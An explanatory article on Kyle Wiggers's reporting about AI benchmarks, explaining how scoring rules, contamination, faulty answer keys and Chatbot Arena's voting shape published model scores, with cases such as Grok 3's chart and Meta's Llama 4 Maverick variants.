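# Kyle Wiggers on AI benchmarks and disputed model scores

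## Who Kyle Wiggers is and how AI models get their scores

Kyle Wiggers is a technology journalist who covered artificial intelligence for the news site TechCrunch from March 2022 to June 2025. He often wrote about benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with scoring rules that companies and researchers use to compare AI models. Companies usually publish a new model's benchmark scores alongside those of rival models, and many readers assume that the model with the highest score is the best. In some articles, Wiggers examined whether popular benchmarks measure anything that ordinary users need, and in others he examined how a company had arrived at a single disputed score.

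Wiggers graduated from Ohio University, worked as a search-optimization editor at the site Fatherly, and wrote for Digital Trends and several gadget blogs. He then covered AI as a senior staff writer at the technology news site VentureBeat. The trade site Talking Biz News reported his later moves. His first day at TechCrunch was March 28, 2022, according to Roush (2022), in *Wiggers departs VentureBeat for TechCrunch*. TechCrunch made him its AI editor in March 2025, according to Roush (2025), in *Wiggers named AI editor at TechCrunch*. On June 6, Roush (2025), in *AI editor Wiggers leaving TechCrunch*, reported that he would leave the following week for a communications job.

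VentureBeat was writing about flawed tests well before the arguments over chatbots. Its article *MIT study finds systematic labeling errors in popular AI benchmark datasets* covered *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021), a paper that appeared in March 2021, a year before Wiggers left. The article has no byline, so it reflects the site's interests but may not be his work. The researchers checked the answer keys of ten widely used collections of images, text and audio, and estimated that on average at least 3.3% of the labels were wrong, rising to at least 6% for ImageNet, a standard set of photographs. These errors could change which model looked best. According to VentureBeat, the researchers scored models on only the images with wrong labels. The models that had agreed best with the faulty labels did worst once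 the labels were corrected, which suggests that they had learned the pattern of the mistakes.

### The benchmark articles

At TechCrunch the subject became a running one:

- March 7, 2024: exam-style tests, under a headline saying that most AI benchmarks "tell us so little".
- September 5, 2024: Chatbot Arena, a public site that ranks models by users' votes between two anonymous answers.
- January 2025: the late disclosure that OpenAI had funded FrontierMath, a set of expert-level mathematics problems from the nonprofit Epoch AI.
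- February 2025: a chart from Elon Musk's company xAI that compared its model Grok 3 with a rival under a different scoring method.
- April 2025: Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, whose version on Chatbot Arena differed from the one widely available to developers.
- April 2025: OpenAI's model o3, which did worse on FrontierMath in Epoch AI's own test than OpenAI had stated in December.
- April 2025: crowdsourced tests, in which members of the public supply the prompts and the votes.

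The evidence that Wiggers wrote these articles himself is strongest for those on Chatbot Arena, FrontierMath's funding and Llama 4. The summary site FeedBagel lists him as the author of *Epoch AI criticized for delayed disclosure of OpenAI funding for FrontierMath benchmark*, and the Birchtree blog post *Meta got tricky with LLM benchmarks* credits him with the Llama 4 story. The training vendor AI CERTs, on Grok 3, and TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s o3* credit TechCrunch without naming a writer. For the March 2024 article, *Activity Chatbot Arena* (Eliott, 2026), a class handout at Grinnell College, gives a title and date but no author or quotation, so the article's attribution to Wiggers is tentative, as is any account of its argument beyond the headline.

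The passages that other sites quote from Wiggers contain more reporting than opinion. In the opening that Birchtree reproduces, he reports that Maverick ranked second on Chatbot Arena, then says "it seems" Meta had entered a different version. The judgement is in the headline, which calls Meta's benchmarks "a bit misleading". Meta had disclosed the different version in its fine print, and coverage quoted in the blog post *LLaMA Gaming AI Benchmarks* credits TechCrunch with reporting it first.

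The FrontierMath article is even less of a personal argument. The extract on Slashdot's *AI Benchmarking Organization Criticized For Waiting To Disclose Funding from OpenAI* attributes the allegation of impropriety to "some in the AI community", including an Epoch AI contractor who posted as Meemi. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* admitted that Epoch AI had not explained what access OpenAI had to the problems when it announced the partnership, which was part of the complaint. The broadest claims that seem to be Wiggers's own are that most benchmarks aren't very informative and that Chatbot Arena "might not be the best". Outside TechCrunch, these claims appear mainly as headlines, which editors write at many outlets.

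### How a score is made

Suppose a company tests a model on 100 arithmetic word problems, each with a single number as its answer, and publishes the result as a score for "mathematical reasoning". The test and all its figures are invented. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same model can answer the same question differently on a second attempt. On this test the questions fall into four groups:

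| Questions | Attempts that come out right | Wrong attempts | Points from one attempt each (average) | Points from the most common of 64 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 100% | none | 50 | 50 |
| 20 | 40% | many different numbers | 8 | 20 |
| 10 | 20% | mostly the same tempting mistake | 2 | 0 |
| 20 | 0% | any | 0 | 0 |
| **100** | | | **60** | **70** |

With one attempt at each question, a measure usually called pass@1, the model averages 60. If the company instead lets it make 64 attempts at every question and counts only its most common answer, a measure known as cons@64 (for "consensus"), the score rises to 70. In the second group, the right number appears in about 26 of the 64 attempts and the wrong answers vary, so the right one is nearly always the most common. The model loses credit on the ten questions with a tempting mistake, because its most common answer there is wrong.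 A third rule gives credit if any of the 64 attempts is right. This raises the score to 80, because a model with even a 20% chance of answering a question correctly will almost never miss it 64 times in a row. Published results do not always include the scoring rule. *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* (2026), an audit of research papers on AI agents, describes cases where a reader cannot tell whether a score came from a single pass or the best of a thousand tries.

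Luck also affects scores. With one attempt at each question, the score on this test has a standard deviation of about 2.5 points, so a single, honestly reported run will usually score between 55 and 65.

The score also depends on which questions count. If ten of the hopeless problems crash the testing software and the company drops them, the model has 60 right out of 90, or 67%. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* describes a similar real case, in which OpenAI tested o3 and o4-mini on only 477 of the 500 problems in the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified because of trouble with its infrastructure.

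One model name can also cover several versions. The company might test its model with a high limit on test-time compute, the computation a model spends while answering, and then sell the same trained network with a lower one. If the lower limit cuts off the working on five of the 50 sure questions, customers get a model that scores 55. Epoch AI found faults of this kind when it ran openly available models through different hosting companies. Some returned truncated answers, and in one case the setting for how long to reason never reached the model, so all three levels performed alike. A company can also tune a separate variant for a particular style of answer, which was the issue with Llama 4.

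The scaffold is the set of prompts, tools and retry rules that the tester supplies around the model. If the model fails half of the 20 hopeless questions only because the multiplication is long, it would score 70 with a calculator and one attempt at each question. For simple question-and-answer tests, the wording of the prompt now makes less difference than one might expect. Epoch AI tried several prompts and randomness settings on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 hard science questions, and got averages from 74% to 80%. That spread was not statistically significant on so few questions. Epoch AI also found that developers' published scores on that test matched independent runs. Scaffolds matter far more when the model has to carry out a long task with tools. On SWE-bench Verified, switching scaffold changed the result by up to 11% for OpenAI's GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking, an open model.

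Grading can lower a model's score even when its answers are right. If the model writes "12 apples" where the key has "12", a strict program marks it wrong, and four such answers turn a score of 60 into 56. Stanford HAI's *Squashing Fantastic Bugs* describes a real benchmark that accepted "$5" and rejected "$5.00". In the same research, the model DeepSeek-R1 ranked third from the bottom until the researchers revised the faulty benchmarks, and then it climbed. Some tests use a second language model as the grader, and the choice of grader can noticeably change the score.

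Last, the company chooses which scores to publish. If it runs the test five times and publishes the best run, it can expect a score of about 63. If a rival scores 65 with one attempt per question, the company can put its own consensus-of-64 score of 70 in the next column and appear to lead, although it trails by five points when both models get one attempt per question. Every number on that chart would be accurate. The dispute over Grok 3 was about a chart roughly like this.

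### Construct validity, contamination and saturation

None of those changes shows whether the 100 problems were a good test. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure. The invented company calls its result "mathematical reasoning", but the model failed ten problems because of long multiplication and solved them when given a calculator, so on those ten the score measured arithmetic. If the tester changed the names and numbers in the problems and the model's score fell from 60 to 45, that would suggest the model had partly been recalling familiar patterns. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Study identifies weaknesses in how AI systems are evaluated* lists this brittleness among its examples, and reports that around half of the benchmarks reviewed aimed to measure abstract qualities such as reasoning without clearly defining them.

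Contamination is the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data. Say someone posts the 100 problems online with their solutions, and the page ends up in the training data for the company's next model. If that model memorizes the 20 hopeless questions and is otherwise no better, it scores 80 but would still fail 20 new problems of the same kind. The usual check is a held-out set of questions that the developer never sees. A developer who knows how a test works can also train for its format without using its questions. This is a milder form of the problem, but a held-out set of the same type doesn't catch it as easily.

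A test is saturated when the leading models score so near the maximum that it no longer separates them. Errors in the answer key can lower the score that a perfect model would get. If three of the 100 answers in a mathematics test's key are wrong, close to the average rate that Northcutt and colleagues estimated for older datasets, a model that solves every problem correctly will score 97. A rival that scores 99 is no better at mathematics and has probably been exposed to the answer key.

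### Why the judging falls to reporters

In a slower field, peer reviewers would ask how many attempts a model had and what scaffold it used before its score was published. Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026) argue in *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* that leading models are now largely compared in press releases and company blogs instead of peer-reviewed papers. The big AI conferences take five or six months from submission to publication, while a company's announcement makes the news the same afternoon.

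The three researchers collected every benchmark that 11 developers mentioned in announcing 139 models during 2025. They counted 231, and 63.2% of these appeared in only one developer's announcements, so readers had no other developer's scores to compare them with. Developers also described the same benchmark in different ways. LiveCodeBench's makers call it a programming test, but only 53.7% of the announcements that used it presented it as one; DeepSeek and Mistral, among others, offered it as evidence of "reasoning". Baack and colleagues studied what the public and the press see first and left out the technical documents that often accompany a release, so some of the missing detail may be in those documents, which few people read.

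Outside checks are rare. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) assembled 101,955 published results for 5,816 models and found that only one party had reported a score for 98.2% of the model-benchmark pairs. Both the developer and an outsider had reported scores for 180 pairs. For those pairs, the developers' entries included none of the basic details needed to repeat the test, and the outsiders' entries included 16.6% of them.

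Regulators have a stake in these numbers too. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) expects benchmarks to play a central part in carrying out laws such as the EU's Digital Services Act, and calls the methods "far from standardised". Journalists have to decide within hours whether to repeat a score, and it may change in that time. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics amid rare delay* (2026) describes one such case. OpenAI's draft announcement to reporters gave its new model Astra 98.6% on the reasoning test ARC-AGI-3, but the live page later showed 99.99%. OpenAI replied that it always verifies results before publication and that changes between draft and final version are normal. It also pointed to the test's makers, who had measured 99.9% under particular conditions. But figures for other models changed after publication. At 2:23 p.m. on September 3, the page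 showed 87.8% for Fable 5.1, a model from OpenAI's competitor Anthropic. By 5:17 p.m. it showed 78%, and the next day 83%. Reporters who copied the page correctly about three hours apart could have published scores for Fable almost ten points apart.

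## Do exam-style benchmarks show how useful a model is?

Independent pages preserve little of Wiggers's March 2024 article beyond the claim in its headline that most AI benchmarks "tell us so little". The Peak's *Benchmarks are the latest frontier of AI hype*, a newsletter item from about the same time, credits TechCrunch with the view that subjective reviews can be more truthful than a press release. But the item names neither a writer nor an article, so it may refer to a different TechCrunch piece.

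The headline could cover three claims: that the tests don't measure the abilities they are meant to measure, that their scores are inflated or no longer informative, and that a high score doesn't predict whether a model will be useful. Each claim needs its own evidence, because a test can measure algebra fairly, with no leaked questions, and still not predict whether a model will be useful in anyone's job.

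In the same week that the article appeared, Anthropic announced Claude 3 Opus and reported that it scored 86.8% on MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), compared with 86.4% for OpenAI's GPT-4. MMLU is a set of about 16,000 multiple-choice questions in 57 academic subjects. According to Asterisk's *Can You Trust An AI Press Release?*, many people concluded that Opus was significantly better than the GPT-4 then in use. But Anthropic had taken GPT-4's figures from an OpenAI blog post published a year earlier, in March 2023.

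Four months after Wiggers's article, The Markup put much the same criticism to researchers in *Everyone Is Judging AI by These Tests* (2024). The linguist Emily Bender said that the benchmarks lack construct validity. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, said that lawyers don't spend their days answering bar exam questions, so passing the exam showed little about GPT-4's ability to do legal work. Rowan Zellers, lead author of the popular benchmark HellaSwag, said that "we kind of just made these benchmarks up". Google replied that benchmarks help put a model's progress in context, and that it discloses known problems such as leaked questions.

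### Whether the tests measure what they name

In 2024 this was mostly expert opinion. The largest review since then is *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), the Oxford-led study behind the Oxford Internet Institute's announcement. It searched the titles and abstracts of 46,114 papers from six leading conferences for language model benchmarks. A small OpenAI model did the first screening, then 29 experts read the remaining papers and kept 445, each of which introduced a new or substantially changed benchmark.

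Most of these papers (78.2%) defined what they set out to measure, but 47.8% of the definitions were contested. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Only 53.4% of the papers gave any evidence that the test measured what it was supposed to, and 16.0% used statistical tests or uncertainty estimates when comparing results. One of the review's examples is AIME, an American mathematics competition that AI companies often use as a benchmark. Students take it without calculators, so its problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. A good score therefore doesn't predict how well a model will handle larger numbers.

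The review mostly grades how well researchers justified their tests, and a paper that gives no justification can still describe a good test. The judgements are also somewhat unreliable. When two experts read the same paper, their agreement averaged 0.524 on a scale where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect. Because the review covers conference papers, it leaves out benchmarks that companies release without peer review.

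Model scores offer a more direct check. If two tests both measure reasoning, they should rank models in much the same order, and their rankings should be less similar to those from a test of something else. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) applied this idea to 53 models and 56 benchmarks, of which 17 covered capabilities such as reasoning and knowledge and 39 covered safety. It dropped four benchmarks on which the best model barely beat the median one, and four more on which answer formatting had distorted the rankings.

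For every remaining pair of tests, they calculated a rank correlation, which is 1 if both tests put the models in the same order and 0 if the two orders are unrelated. Rankings on reasoning tests agreed with rankings on knowledge tests about as strongly as with those on other reasoning tests. Summarization was the only capability whose rankings agreed less with the rest.

The researchers then repeated the comparison question by question. They fitted one statistical model that gave each AI model a single ability score across a pair of benchmarks, and another that gave it a separate score on each. They tested how well each version predicted the fifth of the answers they had held back. If reasoning and knowledge were distinct, the separate scores should predict noticeably better. For a reasoning test paired with a knowledge test, separate scores improved accuracy by 0.011 on a scale where 0.5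 is guessing and 1 is perfect, less than the 0.016 improvement for two reasoning tests. The method does pick up real differences, since the improvement was 0.062 when the researchers paired tests of refusing harmful requests with tests of refusing too much.

Among tests of reasoning, comprehension and refusal, a shared scoring format predicted similar model rankings better than a shared subject label did. Rankings on BBQ, a test of social bias, were closer to those on a reasoning test than to those on other bias tests. One BBQ question says that Maria and John often go to the gym together and asks who is strong. The correct answer is that nobody can tell. A model might choose John because it is biased or because it reasons badly.

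These results may mean that the labels are unreliable, in which case a company that publishes separate "reasoning" and "knowledge" scores may be reporting the same thing twice. But the strong agreement between scores also suggests that they track something real. Models that do well on one test tend to do well on the others, much as pupils who do well in one school subject often do well in the rest. Desai and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't account for a general ability of this kind, and suggest removing it statistically to see whether the labels explain any of what is left.

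If there is a general ability, a benchmark score is a decent guide to a model's overall strength but a poor guide to what it is good at. The choice of models in the study probably makes scores look like a better guide to overall strength than they are for buyers. The open models ranged from 0.5 billion to 685 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a trained network), and a very large model will beat a tiny one at nearly everything. Someone choosing among three leading models is comparing near equals, so the models' particular strengths matter more. Whether or not there is a general ability, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell's warning in *AI now beats humans at basic tasks* (2024) applies. She warns that a model that beats people on a test named after a general ability hasn't necessarily beaten them at the ability.

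### Leaked and faulty questions

A developer can look for contamination by searching its training data for the test's questions. Outsiders rarely have that data, so they rely on indirect signs. Some benchmark makers add a canary string, a unique sequence of random characters, to their files. If a model can complete the string, its training data almost certainly included those files. This check misses copies without the string, such as a forum post where someone retyped the questions.

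Another method is to write new questions of the same kind and see whether scores fall. Researchers did this for GSM8K, a widely used set of grade-school word problems, and models did significantly worse on the new questions. Bean and colleagues conclude that contamination has probably contributed to the rise in GSM8K scores, although they still consider the benchmark a generally valid test of grade-school mathematics. Scores could also fall because the new questions are harder, but that should lower every model's score. A fall is therefore better evidence of contamination when some models' scores drop much more than others'.

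Bean and colleagues also describe a slower effect that searching the training data would not detect. When a field spends years trying to raise its scores on one benchmark, researchers keep the techniques that happen to suit it. Scores can then rise faster than the underlying ability, even if no model was trained on the benchmark's questions.

It is easier to prove that questions are faulty. In *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025) estimated that about 5% of GSM8K's questions are invalid. (Stanford HAI's announcement turned this into one in twenty benchmarks, a much larger claim.) The researchers looked for questions that strong models got wrong and weak models got right, since a sound question should usually show the opposite pattern. Human experts then read the flagged questions, and across nine benchmarks, up to 84% of them had evident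 flaws. When most models get nearly all the sound questions right, a few bad ones can decide the ranking. DeepSeek-R1's poor ranking also came from GSM8K, and the revision lifted the model to second place.

In the largest audit so far, *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 to examine 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks. The model flagged major faults in 25.7% of the tasks, such as instructions that left out something essential, missing software or graders that rejected correct solutions. That percentage is a rough estimate. In a check on Terminal-Bench 2, which tests AI agents at a computer's command line, the audit method caught 14 of 21 faults that its maintainers had fixed independently. It also flagged others they hadn't fixed, and a manual review confirmed most of the major ones it covered.

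These faults often make models look worse than they are. When Wang and colleagues removed the faulty tasks, average performance rose by 9.9% on the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified and by 9.6% on Terminal-Bench 2. Leaked questions inflate scores, so a published score may contain errors in both directions. OpenAI has stopped using SWE-bench Verified in its internal evaluations. When it explained why, it cited two tasks as examples of unreliable grading, and the AI auditor had flagged both without seeing that explanation.

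The audit also suggests why exam-style questions remain popular. Mathematics tests had the lowest rate of major faults, at 13.2%, compared with 38.4% for tests of professional work and 41.5% for medical tests. A mathematics problem usually has one number as its answer, while a realistic task can have several good answers that its author never thought of. Making tests more like real work, as critics of exams want, makes them harder to grade.

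### Humanity's Last Exam

By the time of Wiggers's article, the leading models scored in the high eighties on MMLU, which left little room for improvement. The Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI tried to make a much harder test, Humanity's Last Exam. They wanted questions at the frontier of expert knowledge, with definite answers that a model couldn't simply look up. In *Humanity's Last Exam* (January 2025), Phan and colleagues reported a best score of 8% on the full set. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 74.2% with tools.

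The exam has lost most of its headroom in under two years, though at 74.2% it isn't saturated. *Benchmark Health Index* (February 2026) ranked it first on a combined measure of how well a benchmark separates models, how far it is from saturation and how widely developers use it. The exam scored 0.63 for distance from saturation, compared with 0.21 for the 2024 edition of AIME. Both scores predate Fable 5.2.

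Models may be unable to close part of the remaining gap because some of the exam's answers may be wrong. Baack and colleagues cite a July 2025 review by the research organization FutureHouse, which found that published research directly contradicted the answers to about 29% of the exam's text-only chemistry and biology questions. Chemistry, biology and medicine make up about 18% of the exam, so if the same rate holds across all three, about 5% of the whole answer key is in doubt from those subjects alone. The exam's makers have since released a refined set of 1,000 questions called HLE-Diamond. Artificial Analysis gave Claude Opus 5.5 a score of 68% on it in *Announcing Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5* (October 2026). High scores therefore don't depend on the faulty questions or on developers testing their own models.

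Mathematics accounts for 41% of the exam, so progress in mathematics could explain a large part of the rise in the best score, but not all of it. Even a model that went from answering no mathematics questions correctly to answering all of them would gain only 41 points. The best score rose by 66, so at least 25 points must have come from other subjects. Some of the gain may reflect the use of tools rather than real improvement, or contamination, since the questions have been public since early 2025. But neither seems likely to account for most of a ninefold increase, given the independent result on the refined set.

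The rise shows that models can now answer most of a large set of specialist questions that they couldn't answer in early 2025. It is weaker evidence that they are useful. The exam's questions were meant to be precise, unambiguous and solvable, but clients and patients rarely bring problems in that form. The paper introducing the exam also cautioned that a high score alone would not show that a model can do research independently.

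### Scores and useful work

For *More than Marketing?*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2024) interviewed 19 people in the United States who worked in research, product development or policy. All of them used benchmarks to compare models, but a low score was more likely to rule a model out than a high score was to get it approved. One research engineer called a very bad result a "hammer blow" that could end a project. A software developer had never seen anyone base a decision about launching a product on a benchmark.

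If benchmarks track general ability, a model that does badly on simple tasks will probably do badly at the job too, but one that does well may still lack something the job requires. A senior engineer compared scores to body weight, which is useful for tracking one person from week to week but much less useful for comparing two people's health. A doctoral student who studied medical AI said multiple-choice results didn't reflect how models performed in clinical settings.

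Academic researchers were more satisfied, because in their work a better score was enough for a new model to count as an improvement. Product and policy workers generally wanted tests based on their own tasks, along with human judgement, which public voting sites such as Chatbot Arena collect on a large scale. The interviews show that experienced users weren't relying on published scores alone, but they cover what 19 people believed about the models of 2024 and don't establish how well scores predicted success at work.

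Benchmarks hardly measure some useful abilities. Reiter (2025), in *benchmarks distract us from what matters*, objected when people dismissed the improved emotional abilities of OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as hard to measure. Reiter argued that such abilities matter in software for patients, and had tried and failed to get support for building benchmarks in this area. Reiter considers the dismissal circular: people regard an ability as less important because few have tried to measure it, and then see less reason to measure it.

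Programming is where benchmark gains should be easiest to find in real output. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, as MIT Sloan (September 2026) reported in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* Downloads did not rise to match. This is plausibly because someone still has to decide what to build, review the changes and find users, and writing code faster doesn't by itself speed up those steps.

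*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He and colleagues, July 2026) found a closer match between ability and output. It followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered them to double their output with AI. The number of pull requests, or proposed code changes, per developer did double, but this alone is weak evidence because developers could reach the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. However, the share of changes that the firm later reversed did not rise, which suggests that the extra code was mostly sound.

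Both results fit the view that models have become much better at writing code, as rising scores on programming tests imply. They differ mainly in how late in the process the researchers measured. Neither result shows how much a company would gain by switching to a model that scores five points higher, which is what readers of benchmark charts usually want to know.

### What companies choose to publish

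A buyer trying to judge how useful a model is has to start from the scores in developers' announcements. Most of the benchmarks that Baack and colleagues collected from 2025 announcements were cited by only one company, and 38.5% were cited for only one model. The few widely shared tests are mostly exam-style. AIME 2025 was the most common, appearing in 46.8% of announcements, and 74.5% of announcements cited at least one of the five most popular tests of general knowledge and reasoning. Mathematics, physics, chemistry and biology are prominent in those five, although the tests' creators describe much broader aims.

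Criticism seems to have had little effect on these choices. More than 60% of the mentions of Humanity's Last Exam came after FutureHouse published its review of the disputed answers. Companies also reported scores on 36 benchmarks that they had wholly or partly created, and OpenAI alone highlighted ten of its own. Such tests aren't necessarily bad, since a company may well understand its customers' needs better than an outside researcher does, but the company controls the questions, the scoring rule and the decision to publish.

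In 2025, announcements began to feature mathematics, coding and general knowledge less often, and more often featured tests of AI agents, which have to plan and use tools. All 12 of the strategic planning benchmarks in the collection dated from that year. Agent tests are closer than multiple-choice exams to the work people want done, but they are harder to build well. Wang and colleagues found major faults in 20.6% of the agent and tool-use tasks they audited.

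## Chatbot Arena and Meta's Llama 4

Chatbot Arena, later renamed LMArena and now just Arena, has no fixed questions or answer key. Academic researchers, most of them at the University of California, Berkeley, began collecting votes on it in April 2023. A visitor types any prompt, and two unnamed models answer it side by side. The visitor can continue the conversation, then votes for one answer, calls a tie or says both are bad. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), the founders' own account, says they also filter out conversations that name a model or company, so that reputation can't sway the result. By January 2024 the site had about 240,000 votes from 90,000 users. The average conversation had only 1.3 turns, so most votes judged a single reply.

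The site turns the votes into ratings with the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method that is also used to rate players in sports and online games. Software looks for the set of ratings that makes the recorded votes most likely. If one model's rating is d points higher than another's, its expected share of wins against that model is:

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

A lead of 100 points gives an expected win rate of 1/(1 + 10^(−0.25)), or about 64%. A lead of 11 points gives 52%, and a lead of 400 points gives odds of ten to one. The ratings can also be used to predict results between models that no visitor has compared. If model A leads B by 100 points and B leads C by 100, A should win 76% of its votes against C. A tie counts as half a win for each side. Only the gaps between ratings have meaning, so the site fixes the scale by giving one older model, Mixtral 8x7B, a rating of 1,114.

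This design appealed to people who distrusted fixed tests. Chiang and colleagues argued that such tests leak into training data over time, leave out open-ended requests and need a correct answer where there may not be one. In July 2024 the journalist Benj Edwards said standard benchmarks weren't necessarily sound and that sites like Chatbot Arena were a better way to judge new models. The software developer Simon Willison quoted the passage on his blog.

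However, the prompts repeat more often than the design suggests. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined about 197,000 prompts that the site had sent to one developer's models. On average, about 20% of each month's prompts were duplicates or near-duplicates, and 7.3% of the prompts from December 2024 appeared again word for word in January.

### Who votes and what they reward

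Wiggers's September 2024 article questioned the industry's enthusiasm for Chatbot Arena. Little of its argument appears in independent sources, but Singh and colleagues cite it when they say that the site's users lean towards developers. Such users may ask too many puzzles and mathematics problems, or questions like how many times r appears in "strawberry". In one released sample of 33,000 conversations, dozens of questions mentioned *Star Trek* and none mentioned Chaucer. Only the subject of Wiggers's April 2025 article, crowdsourced tests, is on record, so the objections below come from researchers and may not match his.

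The organizers answered that the prompts were varied enough to cover a wide range of uses, and that the votes agreed well with those of expert raters. The share of prompts in languages other than English also rose from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025, according to Singh and colleagues.

A wider mix of voters makes a single ranking harder to interpret. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (Moondra, Lanka and colleagues, 2026) analyzed about 89,000 votes on 52 models and found that rankings differed sharply between languages. Grok 4 ranked in the top five overall but last among speakers of Afro-Asiatic languages, which include Arabic and Hebrew. Some of the language groups are small, which makes their rankings noisy, but random groups of votes did not produce differences as large. An overall ranking that accurately describes the whole pool of voters could therefore mislead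 a company choosing a chatbot for Arabic-speaking customers.

Voters also respond to how an answer looks. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026) examined about 137,000 votes on Compar:IA, a similar French site, and found that bold text and varied vocabulary were the features most consistently associated with winning. To account for the effect of style, Arena's organizers added answer length and formatting to the rating calculation, so they can estimate how models would rank if their styles were alike. This adjustment changes the ranking, but it can't show whether style is a bias, because clear headings can make a long answer more useful, and the adjustment would then discount a real improvement.

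A deeper objection is that people may prefer a wrong answer. *Who Defines "Best"?* (2026) argues that votes favor apparent helpfulness and only weakly reflect factual correctness, honesty and safety. Someone who doesn't already know the answer will struggle to notice a confident mistake. The reported agreement with experts is some reassurance, but it is based on models from early 2024, whose errors were probably easier to spot.

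One recent result supports the site's method. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, studied 1.26 million votes cast from May 2023 to August 2024 on pairs of unchanged models. For 14 pairs that came up often in both years, the share of "both are bad" votes rose from 15.5% to 23.3%. The same voters became harsher over time, apparently because better models had raised their expectations. But when voters chose a winner, the stronger model's share of wins showed no trend in 2024. Asking people which of two answers is better therefore seems to give steadier results than asking whether an answer is good, although voters can still consistently favor the wrong qualities.

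### The two versions of Maverick

Meta released its Llama 4 models on Saturday, April 5, 2025. Ahmad Al-Dahle, Meta's head of generative AI, said in the announcement that one of the models, Maverick, had a "best-in-class performance to cost ratio" (reproduced in Willison, 2025). As evidence, he cited "an experimental chat version" that scored 1417 on LMArena, which placed it second.

Wiggers then reported that this version seemed to differ from the one developers could download. Meta's documentation described the tested model as tuned for conversation. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* reported that several testers found Maverick performed very differently on LMArena than elsewhere, even when they used Meta's recommended system prompt.

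Meta denied cheating. A spokesperson told TechCrunch that the company experimented with many variants, and that the tested model was a chat-optimized one "that also performs well on LM Arena". The spokesperson defended the practice and did not dispute that the two versions were different.

The site's organizers largely sided with the critics. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025) on April 8, they said Meta had not interpreted their policy as they expected developers to, and should have made it clearer that it had customized the model to appeal to human voters. They released more than 2,000 of the model's battles for public inspection, promised to tighten their rules and added the downloadable version to the site. By April 11 that version ranked 32nd, according to a user's post reproduced in *Meta's plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*.

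A fall of 30 places may reflect only a small difference in quality, because ranks can exaggerate differences when many models have similar ratings. Moondra and colleagues report that only 50 points separated the top 50 models in May 2026. They calculate that this gap gives the first-placed model a 53% chance of beating the 50th, though the standard formula gives 57%. On either figure, someone who spent an afternoon using two models ranked dozens of places apart might not notice a difference.

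In January 2026 Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times that Llama 4's results were "fudged a little bit". He said the team had used different models for different benchmarks to get better results. LeCun did not run the group that built Llama 4, so his account may not be first-hand, but his seniority makes it damaging. His account also suggests that the practice went beyond Chatbot Arena.

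Meta disclosed, in both Al-Dahle's announcement and the small print, that an experimental chat version had earned the score. But Al-Dahle did not say in the announcement that developers couldn't get that version, or how much worse the downloadable one would do with the same voters. His claim about value for money also combined the experimental version's score with what was presumably the downloadable version's cost. Meta also did not say how many other variants it had tried on the site. That number became public only through outside research later that month.

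### The best of 27 variants

*The Leaderboard Illusion*, by Singh and colleagues, drew on records of 2 million battles and covered 243 models from 42 developers. Because the public records leave out unreleased models, the researchers also ran about 5,800 battles of their own between January and March 2025, asking the anonymous models in each one who they were. Many gave answers such as "Llama, trained by Meta". The researchers used these answers to identify 27 private Meta variants on the main leaderboard in the month before Llama 4's release, and another 16 on the leaderboard for models that handle images. Google had ten private variants, and academic laboratories had none. Models can name the wrong developer, so the counts aren't exact, but Arena did not dispute them in its published reply.

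Testing many variants and publishing only the best score inflates that score, even if the variants are equally good. Suppose a developer tests 27 equally good variants. Each rating is based on a limited number of votes, so the variant with the highest score will usually be one of the luckiest. On average, its score will be about two standard deviations too high. With a typical error of five points, it would appear about ten points better than it is, while a rival that submitted one model would get no such boost.

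The two sides disagreed mainly about the size of the effect. The paper's first simulation suggested a gain of around 100 points. The site's organizers objected in a technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, that the researchers had drawn scores from a bell curve whose width they had chosen, and that this width determined the result. A later version of the paper gives a gain of about 50 points for 20 variants, although one of its summary boxes still gives about 100 points for ten. The organizers' simulation, based on real votes, showed a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes.

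Their figure is plausible as an estimate of luck alone. With 3,000 votes against evenly matched opponents, a rating has a standard error of roughly five or six points, and the best of 50 equal variants should score a little over two standard errors too high. This excess shrinks as new votes arrive, and about half of it disappears if a model had 3,000 votes before release and gets 3,000 more afterwards. But companies announce their scores on launch day, before the excess has shrunk.

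An eleven-point gap means people prefer one model only negligibly more often than the other, but it can still change a model's rank. Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a small model, Aya Vision 8B, which scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. The organizers replied that the margins of error overlapped, so the difference was ordinary noise. They were right, but this doesn't answer the objection, because a developer that can keep the higher of two scores benefits from the noise.

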